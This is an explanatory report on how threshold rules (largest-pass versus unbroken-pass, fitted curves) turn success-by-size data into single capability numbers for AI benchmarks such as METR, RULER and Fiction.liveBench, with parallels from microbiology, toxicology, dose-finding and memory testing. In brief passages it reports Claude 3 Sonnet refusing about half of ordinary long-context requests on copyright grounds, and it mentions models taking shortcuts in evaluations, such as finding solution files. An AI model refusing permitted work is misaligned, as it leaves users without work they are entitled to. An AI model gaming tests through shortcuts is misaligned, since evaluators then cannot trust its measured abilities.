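A fitted curve can also put the threshold outside the range of sizes tested. If the evaluator had tested only sizes 1 to 5 in the twelve-size record, the model would have failed once in 25 trials, at size 4. A logistic curve fitted to those trials crosses 50% at 13.3, whereas one fitted to all twelve sizes crosses at 7.8. If the model had also succeeded in that one trial, there would have been no failures, and the fit would have had no finite threshold.

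METR has this problem with its strongest models. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In March, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as Ajeya Cotra of METR reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of that interval was more than twice the largest size tested. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

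A few tasks can change the estimate a lot in this range. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks that the model did well on. Human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that about 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, so the longest recorded times are probably overestimates, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

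Even a good fit within the tested range doesn't justify extending the curve beyond it. Nguyen and Fithian point out that we have no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same relation between human time and difficulty, because the curve could flatten again or become much steeper. An isotonic fit avoids this error because it gives no estimate beyond the largest tested size.

### The number of rules a model can follow

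The same approach works for sizes other than time, such as the number of word-replacement rules in *Instruction Capacity*. The study uses 642,430 replacements by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and estimates that the fitted success rate is 0.95 at about 37 or 38 rules, or at 18 or 19 when every word in the text needs replacing.

The follow-up uses a bar of 0.5 instead. Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, found that some requests are harder than others, and that the spread in difficulty changes with the load. At high bars, this spread pulls the average success rate below the rate for a typical request. If a typical request succeeds at a rate of 0.95 and difficulty varies with a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the average is only about 0.87. At a typical rate of 0.5, the easier and harder requests cancel out, and the average stays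 at 0.5 whatever the spread. A threshold at 0.5 therefore doesn't depend on the load at which the evaluator estimates the spread.

Kutomanov measured seven models, including GPT-4o mini, and found capacities of 10 to 36 rules. GPT-4o mini's capacity at a bar of 0.5 is thus lower than its earlier capacity at 0.95, which is impossible on a single falling curve. The follow-up also changed the statistical model and stopped counting replacements that a language model missed because it had lost its place in the text. These changes must have outweighed the effect of the lower bar, so capacities from the two papers shouldn't be compared.

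### When the true curve does not fall

Nguyen and Fithian explicitly assume that the success curve falls as tasks get longer, because otherwise it could reach the same success rate at several task lengths and the time horizon would not be well defined. Logistic and isotonic fits impose this assumption, so they produce a single threshold even when it is false.

For Qwen's list counting, isotonic regression pools the lengths from 11 to 14, where the model got 1, 15, 5 and 17 lists right out of 20, and gives them all a success rate of 0.475. At a bar of 0.40, the fitted threshold is therefore 14 items, although the model almost always fails at 11. At a bar of 0.80, it is 10, which doesn't show that the model recovers at 14. A logistic curve does no better, since it crosses 50% at about 12 items and gives a success rate of well over one half at 11. More trials wouldn't help, because the fit would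 still average the dip with the recovery.

The evaluator can detect this by checking how probable each size's results are under the fitted curve. If the true rate at 11 items were 0.475, the model would get one or no lists right out of 20 in about one of every 20,000 runs. Even allowing for 11 being the most extreme of 13 lengths, the falling curve can't be right. The exceptions in the twelve-size record are much less surprising. With a true rate of 0.67 at size 6, the model would succeed at most twice in five trials about 21% of the time. With a true rate of 0.27 at size 11, it would succeed at least three times about 12% of the time. Those results give no good reason to reject a falling curve, although five trials per size could easily miss a real dip.

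Flat stretches in a monotone fit also need checking against the observed rates. Pooling turned the dip at size 6 into a flat stretch from 6 to 8, and would have done so whether the dip was real or due to chance. Nguyen and Fithian plot the estimated difficulty of every task alongside their spline, so readers can compare its flat region with the individual estimates.

Another option is a curve that is allowed to rise. Kutomanov chooses the form of each fitted curve by how well it describes the data and allows it to rise, and METR's comparison includes a rolling average and a local regression, which can both rise. Such a curve can show a real dip, but it can also cross the bar several times. The evaluator then has to choose between the first crossing and the last, which is the same choice as between the unbroken-pass and largest-pass rules.

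## Has the choice of rule changed published AI results?

The two rules give different thresholds only when a model fails at one size and passes at a larger one, so a table of scores by size is enough to check whether a published threshold depends on the rule. In the largest such table, from the long-context benchmark RULER, no model shows this pattern. It does appear in tests with a few dozen questions or fewer at each size, where the choice of rule can change which model ranks first.

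### RULER's effective lengths

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 language models on texts of 4K, 8K, 16K, 32K, 64K and 128K tokens (K means thousand). The 13 tasks include finding facts hidden in a long text, following chains of variable assignments and picking out the most common words. Each model attempted 500 examples of each task at each length, and its score at a length is its average over the 13 tasks. The passing score is 85.6%, the score of an older model, Llama 2-7B, at 4K.

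The paper defines a model's effective length as the maximum length "exceeding the threshold". Taken literally, this is the largest-pass rule, but the paper also describes models falling below the threshold before they reach the length their developers claim, which assumes a single crossing. *Do long context windows actually work?*, a newsletter post by danjcleary, explains the effective-length column in both ways. It defines effective length as the rightmost column with a score above the threshold, then gives the example of GPT-4, which "stays above" the threshold through 64K.

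The two rules give the same answer for every model so far in the public *RULER* table. The table now lists 44 models besides Llama 2-7B, and none of them falls below the 85.6% threshold at one length and then passes at a longer one. Scores rise with length somewhere in only seven of the 44 rows. The largest rise is 2.1 points, for EXAONE-4.0-1.2B, and in all seven rows the scores before and after the rise are above the threshold.

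A different bar could make the two thresholds differ, though only in a few rows. Mistral-Nemo scored 87.8, 87.2 and 87.7 at the three shortest lengths. At a bar of 87.5%, its largest-pass threshold would be 16K and its unbroken-pass threshold 4K. At the same bar, EXAONE-4.0-1.2B would pass only at 16K. No bar would make the thresholds differ in more than two rows at once.

Gaps are rare here partly because the samples are large. With 6,500 examples at each length, a score near the bar has a standard error of at most 0.44 points. Every model that crosses the bar drops by at least 2.6 points when it does, about four times the standard error of a difference between two lengths.

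Averaging also smooths the curves. If a model's score on one of the 13 tasks dipped by 20 points at some length, its average would fall by about 1.5 points. Individual tasks could therefore have gaps that the table doesn't show, and the scores for a single task are more useful to someone who needs a model only for that task.

### What does move RULER's numbers

Some of the lengths in the table don't follow from the bar at all:

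| Model | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Listed effective length | Largest length above 85.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 96.4 | 96.1 | 94.0 | 85.1 | over 128K | 64K |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | 93.0 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 84.4 | over 128K | 64K |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.8 | 91.2 | 82.1 | 77.4 | 64K | 32K |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.0 | 87.8 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 64K | 32K |
| EXAONE-4.0-1.2B | 88.8 | 81.1 | 77.4 | none | 32K | 16K |
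| Qwen3-32B | 96.2 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 85.6 | over 128K | 64K |

The first five are each one step too high. Qwen3-32B's score at 128K equals the bar, so it passes only if ties count, but the paper's definition requires a score above the bar. All six rows have an asterisk, which marks results that the table's maintainers copied from other papers instead of measuring themselves. A lower bar for these rows wouldn't explain the listed lengths, because Qwen3-4B gets credit for 64K with a score of 77.8, while Qwen3-30B-A3B gets no credit for 128K with 79.2. The most likely explanation is a clerical error, which has doubled the effective length of five models. The choice of rule doesn't change any model's effective length in this table.

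Small differences in score can also change a model's listed length. InternLM2.5, whose developers claim a context of a million tokens, scored 88.1 at 4K and 85.5 at 8K. It missed the bar at 8K by 0.1 points, so its effective length is 4K. Six other models have a score within 0.3 points of the bar at some length. The bar is Llama 2-7B's measured score, which has a similar margin of error. If that score were 0.3 points lower, the listed lengths of three models would double, and if it were 0.4 points higher, those of three others would halve.

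InternLM2.5's effective length is especially sensitive to the threshold because its score falls slowly as the context gets longer. It scored 84.5 at 16K and 82.7 at 32K, so a threshold of 82% would give it an effective length of 32K, eight times the listed 4K.

An evaluator could also set the bar relative to each model's own score on short texts, to measure how well the model keeps up its performance as the text grows. With the bar at 85% of a model's own 4K score, InternLM2.5 would need 74.9 and GPT-4 would need 82.1, and both would pass up to 64K. GPT-4 also reaches 64K under the fixed bar, but InternLM2.5 reaches only a sixteenth of that length. No row has a gap under the relative bar either.

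Hsieh and colleagues considered the threshold too coarse for comparing models, so they ranked them by weighted averages. One average gives the six lengths weights of 1 to 6 from shortest to longest, and the other reverses the weights. Neither average requires a choice between the two rules, since a ten-point dip at 16K lowers the first average by 1.4 points regardless of the score at 32K. But the choice of weights can greatly change a model's rank. Mistral-Large-2411 ranks sixth of 34 models if short texts count most and eighteenth if long texts do, because its score falls from 85.9 at 64K to 48.1 at 128K.

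### Nine or twenty trials per size

Gaps are much more common with small samples. *TimeStampEval* (McCammon, 2025) gave models the transcript of a day in the US Congress, about 2,800 sentences long, and a quotation from it. The model had to return the quotation's start and end times, correct to the millisecond. The size is the number of consecutive sentences in the quotation, which was 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10.

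An early pilot on word-for-word quotations used nine trials per length. Suppose a model passes at one and two sentences, then gets six out of nine right at three sentences, all nine at five, and four at ten. With a pass mark of 80%, its largest-pass threshold is five sentences and its unbroken-pass threshold is two. With a pass mark of two-thirds, both thresholds are five, because six out of nine exactly meets the pass mark.

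Results like these wouldn't be unusual. With nine trials at each of the five lengths, a model with a true success rate of 0.9 at every length would miss the 80% bar at one length and pass it at a longer one about 61% of the time. With a true rate of 0.8, this would happen about 80% of the time. Two models of equal ability could easily get very different thresholds under either rule.

McCammon describes the pilot as "broad but noisy" and used it mainly to design a larger experiment, in which six models each completed 540 trials per condition. If those trials were split evenly over the five lengths, each length would have 108, enough to reduce the 61% to less than 1%.

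*Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*, by nrehiew, presents LongCodeEdit, a benchmark in which a model must find and fix the one function containing deliberate errors in a long series of Python functions. It has 20 samples for each range of lengths, up to 128K tokens, and defines effective context length as the maximum length at which performance "remains high and stable". The word "stable" suggests that every shorter length must also pass, but there is no numerical pass mark, so nobody can apply either rule exactly.

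nrehiew sensibly reports ranges for most models instead of single lengths. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 reach the full 128K, Claude Sonnet 4 lies between 64K and 128K, and Grok-4 between 16K and 32K. Kimi K2 is "<32k", which overlaps with Grok-4's range and leaves their order open.

With 20 samples at each length, the order of neighboring models could be due to chance anyway. The best models score around 90% on the shorter inputs. A model with a true success rate of 90% at each of five lengths would pass an 85% bar at all five only 49% of the time, and 42% of the time it would fail at one length and pass at a longer one.

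A harder version of the benchmark leaves out the test cases that help a model recognize the faulty function. Models score 60% to 70% on it at 8K, the first length, so with a bar of 80% they would all fail there and the choice of rule wouldn't matter. With a bar of 65%, one or two answers could determine which models pass at 8K.

### Stories with 36 questions

According to Epoch AI, Fiction.liveBench has 36 questions about its stories, but fewer seem to have counted at 120,000 tokens. At that length, The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 28.1% for Llama 4 Maverick and 15.6% for Llama 4 Scout. None of these scores is possible with 36 questions. All three fit 32 questions, with 29, 9 and 5 correct answers. Perhaps some of the stories are too short to appear at that length.

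Gemini got 29 of 32 questions right at 120,000 tokens, the fewest that meet a 90% bar. With one more mistake, it would have scored 87.5% and failed at that length.

If passing requires a perfect score, the two rules give very different thresholds for OpenAI's o3. It scored 100% on texts up to 8K tokens, then fell below 100%, but scored 100% again on the longest texts then in use, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark* gives as 128,000 tokens. Its largest-pass threshold is therefore 128K, 16 times its unbroken-pass threshold of 8K. The article's headline result is the larger number. But a perfect score is a poor bar for a test with 36 questions, because a model with a true success rate of 0.98 would miss at least one about half the time.

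A bar of 90% is more reasonable, and there the rule could decide whether o3 or Gemini ranks higher. After its minor dip at 8K, the June preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed above 90% up to 192K, where o3 collapsed, according to The Decoder. Whether the dip crosses the bar depends on a single answer, since 33 out of 36 is 91.7% and 32 is 88.9%:

| Threshold at a bar of 90% | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June preview) | o3 |
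|---|---|---|
| Largest-pass | at least 192K | 128K |
| Unbroken-pass, if Gemini got 33 or more right at 8K | at least 192K | between 8K and 128K |
| Unbroken-pass, if Gemini got 32 or fewer right at 8K | below 8K | between 8K and 128K |

Under the largest-pass rule, Gemini ranks ahead of o3 whether it made three or four mistakes at 8K. Under the unbroken-pass rule, a fourth mistake would put it behind o3, even though Gemini could still follow the stories at 192K and o3 could not. For someone choosing a model to read very long texts, the largest-pass ranking is more useful here, because three or four mistakes at 8K could be bad luck, while o3's score fell steeply at 192K.

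### Curves that start low

In some tests the smallest size is one of the harder ones. In McCammon's larger experiment, models did best on quotations of two to five sentences and worse on those of one or ten, and this was especially true of the smaller models. The pattern held across text formats and across models from both Google and OpenAI, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A longer quotation may be easier to locate because it has more words to match, until the number of sentences makes the task harder.

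If a model scores below the bar on single sentences but above it on two to five, its unbroken-pass threshold is "below one sentence", while its largest-pass threshold is at least five. Neither is a good summary of a model that works well from two sentences to five.

Changing the prompt can deepen this dip. With the transcript in its original format, putting the quotation before the transcript instead of after it raised accuracy by 14 to 16 percentage points for two to five sentences, but by only about 3 points for single sentences. A better prompt could therefore create a gap by lifting a model over the bar at every length except the shortest.

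The layout of the transcript and the amount of reasoning also had large effects. Gemini 2.5 Flash found about 37% of word-for-word quotations with the worst layout and no reasoning, and about 95% with the best layout and a modest amount of reasoning. With a bar of 80%, the model would fail in the first setup and pass in the second.

Success curves have a similar shape in experiments where models answer questions from retrieved documents. danjcleary's newsletter summarizes more than 2,000 runs by the software company Databricks, which gave 13 models between 2K and 128K tokens of retrieved text. Most models improved at first and then declined, and a few, including GPT-4o, kept improving up to about 64K. Longer retrieved text is more likely to contain the answer, so a failure at 2K may reflect the search more than the model. The unbroken-pass rule would count that failure against the model and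 ignore all results at longer lengths. A range of good lengths, which the newsletter puts at roughly 16K to 32K for most models, suits such a curve better.

Success can also decline for reasons that have little to do with capacity. Claude 3 Sonnet refused fewer than 4% of requests at 16K but about half at 64K, citing copyright. A threshold from those runs would partly measure the size at which the model starts refusing.

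### The longest autonomous run

AI companies sometimes announce how long a model has worked on a task without human help. A record run of this kind is a largest-pass result based on one success, with the other runs left out. If a company starts 50 long runs and each has a 5% chance of succeeding, there is a 92% chance that at least one will succeed. Readers can't calculate the unbroken-pass threshold unless the company also publishes its results on shorter runs.

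Such a record measures how long the model ran, while METR's time horizon for the same model measures how long a skilled person would need, so the two aren't directly comparable. GPT-5's 50% horizon is just over two hours, but that isn't a limit on how long it can run. It might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, or spend a whole day on one because it keeps waiting for tests and fixing its mistakes.

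Suppose a company reports a 30-hour run by a model with a two-hour horizon. If the job would have taken a person three hours, the two figures are compatible. If it would have taken a person 30 hours, the run is a success far above the model's horizon, which a logistic curve allows occasionally. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know how long a person would take, how many runs the company started, and what standard the finished work had to meet.

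### How often the rule mattered

Among the tests with usable records, gaps are rarer in those with more trials per size. With one trial per length, nearly all of Dai and Fan's counting records have a gap. With four or five disks at each margin, at least two of Yang and Wang's 12 models have one. On Fiction.liveBench, with about 36 questions per length, o3 has one at a bar of 100% and Gemini may have one at 90%. With RULER's 6,500 examples per length, none of the 44 models has one. The tests also differ in their tasks and in how closely spaced their sizes are, so the number of trials is not the only reason for the trend.

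The horizon length of Sinha and colleagues doesn't belong in this comparison, because their way of scoring rules out gaps at any sample size.

These counts can't be used to estimate how often the rule matters in AI evaluation generally. RULER's 44 rows aren't a random sample, because they all come from the same 13 tasks at the same six lengths, and many of the models are closely related. If they were a random sample, finding no gap among them would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 7% of such rows have one. Benchmarks that publish a full table of scores may also be more careful than others, with larger samples and fewer gaps. When an evaluator publishes only the threshold, readers can't tell whether the other rule would have given a different number.

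## How do established tests in other fields handle a gap?

Tests of antibiotics, chemicals and human memory also raise a quantity step by step to find a threshold, and sometimes the result changes at one step and changes back at a later one. Most of these fields have a rule for this, set in advance. When one kind of mistake would be worse than the other, the rule usually makes the worse one less likely.

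### A clear well between cloudy ones

To see whether an antibiotic will work against an infection, a laboratory can put the patient's bacteria into a row of small wells, each with twice as much antibiotic as the one before. Wells where the bacteria grow turn cloudy or collect a pellet of cells at the bottom, and the others stay clear. The result is the minimum inhibitory concentration, or MIC. Åhman, Hill and Ilmavirta (2025), in *Reading of broth microdilution MIC endpoints*, give the international standard's definition, which is the lowest concentration that completely inhibits visible growth. This has only one meaning if the wells are cloudy up to some concentration and clear from there on. But a series can also look like this:

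| Antibiotic, mg per liter | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | cloudy | cloudy | clear | cloudy | cloudy | clear | clear | clear |

A clear well is a pass for the antibiotic, and passing should get easier as the concentration rises. The lowest clear well is at 1 mg per liter, which corresponds to the largest-pass threshold. The lowest concentration from which every well upward is clear is 8 mg per liter, which corresponds to the unbroken-pass threshold. If doctors could rely on the drug only when the MIC was 2 mg per liter or less, they would use it under the first reading but not under the second.

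According to Åhman and colleagues, the standard leaves specific reading instructions to EUCAST, the European committee on antibiotic susceptibility testing, or its American counterpart, CLSI. In its reading guide, EUCAST (2022) calls a clear well with cloudy wells on both sides a "skipped well". After one skipped well, the laboratory should repeat the test or report the highest MIC value, which is 8 in this example. If an antibiotic has more than one, the laboratory should report no result for it.

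EUCAST does this to avoid reporting bacteria as susceptible when they aren't. A false "susceptible" can lead a doctor to treat a sick patient with a drug that doesn't work. A false "resistant" also does harm, but the doctor can often choose another antibiotic.

The higher reading is also less affected by false passes, for the same reason as the unbroken-pass threshold. A laboratory that sees more than one skipped well has good reason to distrust the whole series. If each of five wells that should be cloudy has a 1% chance of staying clear because somebody forgot to add bacteria, two or more will stay clear only about once in 1,000 tests.

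EUCAST mentions incorrect inoculation, contamination and heterogeneous resistance among the possible causes of skipped wells. A well that received no bacteria stays clear, which is a false pass. A contaminating microbe that tolerates the drug can turn a clear well cloudy, which is a false fail. Heterogeneous resistance means that some of the patient's bacteria are more resistant than others, so growth may depend on which cells end up in which well. Repeating the test will usually correct the first two problems, but heterogeneous resistance may well produce a skipped well again, and then the higher value is safer to report.

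A draft EUCAST procedure (2026) also lists skipped wells among the causes of irreproducible results. Repeated tests of a reference strain should all be within one doubling of their median. The two readings in the example are three doublings apart, so choosing between them changes the result by more than a good test ordinarily varies.

Under the skipped-well rule, the Qwen model that counted lists would get no threshold at a bar of 0.80, because its passes at 10 and 14 items are each isolated between failures. This seems right, because no single threshold describes that model accurately. The twelve-size record is harder to classify. Size 11 is a skipped well, but sizes 7 and 8 are adjacent passes, and EUCAST's definition covers only a single clear well between cloudy ones.

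Before reading a series, the laboratory has to check that the test worked. Bacteria must grow in a control well with no antibiotic, because otherwise the clear wells don't show that the drug stopped them. The laboratory also checks the number of bacteria, which should be 500,000 per milliliter. It dilutes a small sample about a thousandfold, spreads a tenth of a milliliter on a plate and counts the colonies. The expected count is 50, and about 20 to 80 is acceptable.

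The guide also defines a pass for each type of antibiotic. With most drugs, a well passes only if it is completely clear. With drugs that stop bacteria from multiplying without killing them, growth can fade gradually over several wells, so the person reading the wells ignores tiny pellets. For trimethoprim, 80% less growth than in the control is enough.

### The lowest concentration that does harm

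Toxicologists have the same problem with the opposite goal, because they want to know how much of a chemical the environment can tolerate. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, publishes guidelines for such tests. In its *Freshwater alga and cyanobacteria growth inhibition test* (2011), algae grow in solutions with increasing concentrations of a chemical. The lowest observed effect concentration (LOEC) is the lowest tested concentration where the algae grow significantly worse than in a control without the chemical. The no observed effect concentration (NOEC) is the next tested concentration below the LOEC.

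OECD guidelines also expect every concentration above the LOEC to do at least as much harm. If one of them does less, the experimenter has to explain the choice of LOEC. Take these made-up results:

| Chemical, mg per liter | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth lost, compared with the control | 1% | 12% | 3% | 15% | 40% | 85% |
| Significant harm | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

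If "no significant harm" counts as a pass, the unbroken-pass threshold is 1 and the largest-pass threshold is 4. An experimenter who picks 2 as the LOEC reports an NOEC of 1, while one who dismisses the result at 2 picks 8 and reports an NOEC of 4. The second choice could be correct if, for example, someone had mixed the 2 mg solution wrongly. But if the harm at 2 is real, a regulator who relied on an NOEC of 4 would allow a concentration that slows the algae's growth by 12%.

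EUCAST's rule determines the reading when the test isn't repeated, whereas the OECD's leaves it to the experimenter's judgment. The experimenter must explain that judgment, so a regulator can at least see that there was a choice and disagree with it.

A bigger weakness of the NOEC is that a small experiment makes a chemical look safer. A concentration passes if the experimenter finds no statistically significant harm, and with few flasks of algae even considerable harm may not be significant. Suppose a chemical reduces growth by 10% and the growth in individual flasks varies with a standard deviation of 10%. With three flasks at that concentration and three controls, a test at the 5% level detects the harm only about a third of the time. With 12 of each, it detects the harm about 79% of the time. By contrast, when an AI model has to pass a level-α test at each size, fewer trials make it harder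 to pass.

The guideline also provides for a fitted threshold, such as the concentration that halves the growth rate. Toxicologists are supposed to test concentrations on both sides of this value so that they can interpolate rather than extrapolate.

### The lowest dose that works

In drug development, mistakes in both directions are costly, because too low a dose doesn't help the patient and too high a dose may cause side effects. Wang and Peng (2007), in *An Algorithm to Estimate Monotone Normal Means*, define the minimum effective dose as the lowest dose whose average response beats that of a zero-dose control by a clinically significant margin. Let μ₀ be the average response in the control group, μᵢ the average response at dose i, and δ the required margin. Then there are two ways to define the minimum effective dose:

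lowest effective dose = min { i : μᵢ > μ₀ + δ }

lowest dose from which every dose is effective = min { i : μⱼ > μ₀ + δ for every tested dose j ≥ i }

The first corresponds to the largest-pass threshold and the second to the unbroken-pass threshold. The first is enough for a doctor who gives every patient the same dose. But a doctor who starts low and raises the dose for patients who don't respond needs the second, because otherwise some of those patients could move from a dose that works to one that doesn't.

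Wang and Peng assume that the response never falls as the dose rises, so the two definitions give the same dose. The assumption also helps a trial detect an effect, and they expect a procedure by Tamhane, Hochberg and Dunnett that doesn't use it to miss more of the doses that work.

To apply the assumption, they pool doses whose results are out of order, and prove that this gives the same estimates as isotonic regression. One of their examples is an experiment that tested nine doses and a control, with six animals in each group. The sixth dose had a stronger average response than the seventh and eighth combined, so they give all three doses the same estimate, 73.77.

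Pooling is a problem if the response really falls as the dose increases. Suppose four doses produce true improvements of 0, 12, 4 and 12 points over the control, and a dose needs an improvement of more than 6 points to count as effective. In a large trial, the estimates for doses 2 and 3 would be out of order, so the method would pool them at about 8. Dose 3 would then appear effective, although its true improvement is 4.

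A larger trial makes this mistake more likely. If patients' responses vary with a standard deviation of 6 points, a simple test of the pooled average at the 5% level would wrongly pass dose 3 about 22% of the time with ten patients per group and about 86% of the time with 100. A separate test of dose 3 with ten patients per group would pass it less than 1% of the time. The statistician Peter Bauer warned in 1997 that procedures which assume a monotone response lose control of their error rates when the response isn't monotone.

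It is safer to test each dose separately, starting from the highest, and stop at the first that fails. This limits the chance of a false claim whatever the shape of the true curve, for the reason given earlier for fixed-sequence tests. In the example, dose 4 would pass in a large trial, dose 3 would fail, and testing would stop. The reported dose would be 4, which is correct under the second definition but misses dose 2, which would help patients just as much with less of the drug.

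Wang and Peng make a related complaint that procedures working downward from the highest dose seem to settle on doses that are too high. Their own procedure works upward from the lowest dose, which makes better use of the data when the response is monotone.

### The longest list a person can repeat

Psychologists measure short-term memory by reading out longer and longer lists of digits for a person to repeat. The traditional test stops after two errors in a row. Most people sometimes succeed and sometimes fail over a range of lengths, so the score depends a lot on luck and on when the test stops.

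Woods and colleagues (2011), in *Improving digit span assessment of short-term verbal memory*, compared the traditional scores with a new one, the mean span. They used a computer to present the digits and to adjust the length of the list to the person's performance. The software company Millisecond based its own version on their work, and Borchert, in *Auditory Digit Span Test*, explains how it runs. The test starts with three digits and lasts 14 trials. After a correct answer, the next list is one digit longer. After an error, the person gets another list of the same length, and after a second error in a row, the next list is one digit shorter. A run might go like this:

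| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in the list | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Answer | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |

The software calculates three spans from this record. The traditional span is the last length the person got right before two errors in a row, which is 6. The second is the length of the longest list the person got right, which is 8. The third, the mean span, is the length at which the person should succeed half the time. One way to estimate it is to start at 2.5, half a digit below the shortest list, and add the success rate at each length. Here the rates are 1 at each length from 3 to 6, one third at 7, one half at 8 and zero at 9, which gives a mean span of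 7.3.

The traditional span works like the largest size with every smaller size passing, except that it allows one retry at each length. The longest list is the largest passing size, so it tends to rise with the number of attempts.

Woods and colleagues found that the mean span varied less than the traditional scores, was more consistent when people took the test again, and correlated better with other tests of mental abilities. Some traditional scores are very unreliable. For example, the number of trials before two errors in a row has had a retest correlation as low as 0.12.

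A similar test asks people to remember positions instead of digits. *The Effects of Repeat Testing, Malingering, and Traumatic Brain Injury* reports a retest reliability of 0.84 for the mean span and 0.68 for the traditional maximum. Retest reliability is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people, so the share that comes from noise is about twice as large for the traditional score. By a standard formula, a psychologist would have to average two or three traditional tests to match the reliability of one mean span.

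The mean span uses all 14 trials, including those at lengths above and below the person's limit. According to the study, the traditional scores vary more and systematically underestimate a person's span because they use only the trials before two errors in a row.

For comparing people or following one person over time, the mean span is the better choice because it gives more consistent results on retesting, and a psychologist doing either has no reason to prefer an underestimate. But it doesn't guarantee that the person can reliably repeat every shorter list. The person in the example has a mean span of 7.3 but repeated only one of three lists of seven digits.

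### The largest circuit a quantum computer can run

Builders of quantum computers also use single scores, and two of the best-known ones treat failures at smaller sizes differently. One of them, quantum volume, uses random circuits with as many layers as qubits. For each circuit, an ordinary computer works out which half of the possible outputs should be more likely. The quantum computer passes at a given size if, with high statistical confidence, it produces outputs from that half more than two thirds of the time. Pure noise would produce them half the time. If n is the largest size that passes, the quantum volume is 2ⁿ. Taken literally, this is the largest-pass rule, although the statistical test at each size makes a lucky pass unlikely.

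The company IonQ promotes a different score, the number of algorithmic qubits, which is based on a set of circuits drawn from useful algorithms. A machine's score is the largest N for which it passes every circuit in the set that has at most N qubits and at most N² two-qubit gates. This is an unbroken-pass rule with two measures of size, and a failed circuit counts against a given N only if it is within both limits. If a machine's only failure is on a circuit with 12 qubits and 100 two-qubit gates, its score is 11. If the failed circuit has 12 qubits and 300 two-qubit gates, the score is 17, because the circuit is over the limit of 289 gates at N = 17 but within the limit of 324 at N = 18.

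Adding circuits to the set can lower a machine's score but never raise it, just as testing new sizes can lower a threshold that requires every smaller size to pass. Two machines' scores are comparable only if both ran the same set.

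## What should be fixed before the evaluation is run?

Antibiotic laboratories decide how to read a skipped well before they see one, and AI evaluators can likewise decide in advance how to read a gap in a success curve. The first step is to decide what claim the threshold will support, because that determines which mistake would do more harm.

Suppose a company wants to promise customers that its model can check contracts up to a certain length. A false pass would lead customers to rely on the model where it often fails, while a false failure would only make the promised length shorter than necessary. This claim suits a strict test at each length and the unbroken-pass rule, which reports the largest length at which the model passes and also passes every shorter length tested.

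If a safety team wants to show that a model can't carry out cyberattacks of more than a few steps, a false failure is the worse mistake because it hides a dangerous ability. The largest-pass rule is therefore the better choice, and the bar should be much lower. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail a bar of one half, but an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts with it has an 88% chance of at least one success. Even if a single success counts as a pass, there is about a 35% chance that this model will have no successes in ten trials. The team needs 29 trials per size to bring that chance below 5%.

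If the model succeeds once at a large size and fails at all the sizes around it, the team should investigate the success rather than discard it as noise. The model may have guessed, and scoring random answers the same way shows how likely that is. It may also have taken a shortcut, which the team can check by reading the transcript. If neither explanation fits, one success is enough to show that the model has the ability, and new trials at that size can show how often it succeeds. Ten failures in a row in those trials would not show that the success was an accident, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time will often fail that many times.

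Recent guidance supports matching the measure to the claim but gives no rule for interpreting a single success. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science on behalf of nine countries and the European Union, recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. It also warns of shortcuts such as looking up answers online or finding solution files left in the test environment, but interpreting results is outside its scope. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. They ask developers to report which results would "rule in" or "rule out" an ability, the number of runs, and the mean and maximum scores. Reporting the maximum makes a lone success visible,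 but the standard does not cover what to conclude from the results.

Consistent practices for AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments issued by NIST, the US standards agency. For now, evaluators have to write their own rule, such as "any success above size 6 leads to a review of the transcript and 30 new trials".

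Clinical trials already treat the two kinds of mistake differently. Stopping a trial early because the drug works generally takes more evidence than stopping it because the drug does harm, according to ICH E9, an international guideline on trial statistics, which the FDA published in the United States as *International Conference on Harmonisation; Guidance on Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials; Availability* (1998).

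### Choosing the rule after the results

Suppose an evaluator had not chosen a rule before seeing the results of the twelve-size record. They could report 5, because every size up to 5 passed and size 6 failed. They could report 8, because the failure at size 6 was probably bad luck and the isotonic and two-regime fits both give 8. Or they could report 11, because the model succeeded there three times out of five, the same standard applied at every other size. All three arguments are reasonable, and a reader who sees only one can't tell that the others were available. If the evaluator had not fixed the bar either, they could also justify 3 or 9.

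The choice of method can also decide which of two models ranks higher. A second model that got every task right up to size 7 and none beyond it would have a threshold of 7 under all three methods. The model in the twelve-size record would rank below it under the unbroken-pass rule, with a threshold of 5, but above it with an isotonic fit (8) or under the largest-pass rule (11).

An evaluator who always reports the highest of the three numbers is in effect using the largest-pass rule, because neither of the other two can exceed the largest passing size. The result has that rule's risk of a false pass, even if the evaluator calls it a fitted threshold or the limit of reliable use.

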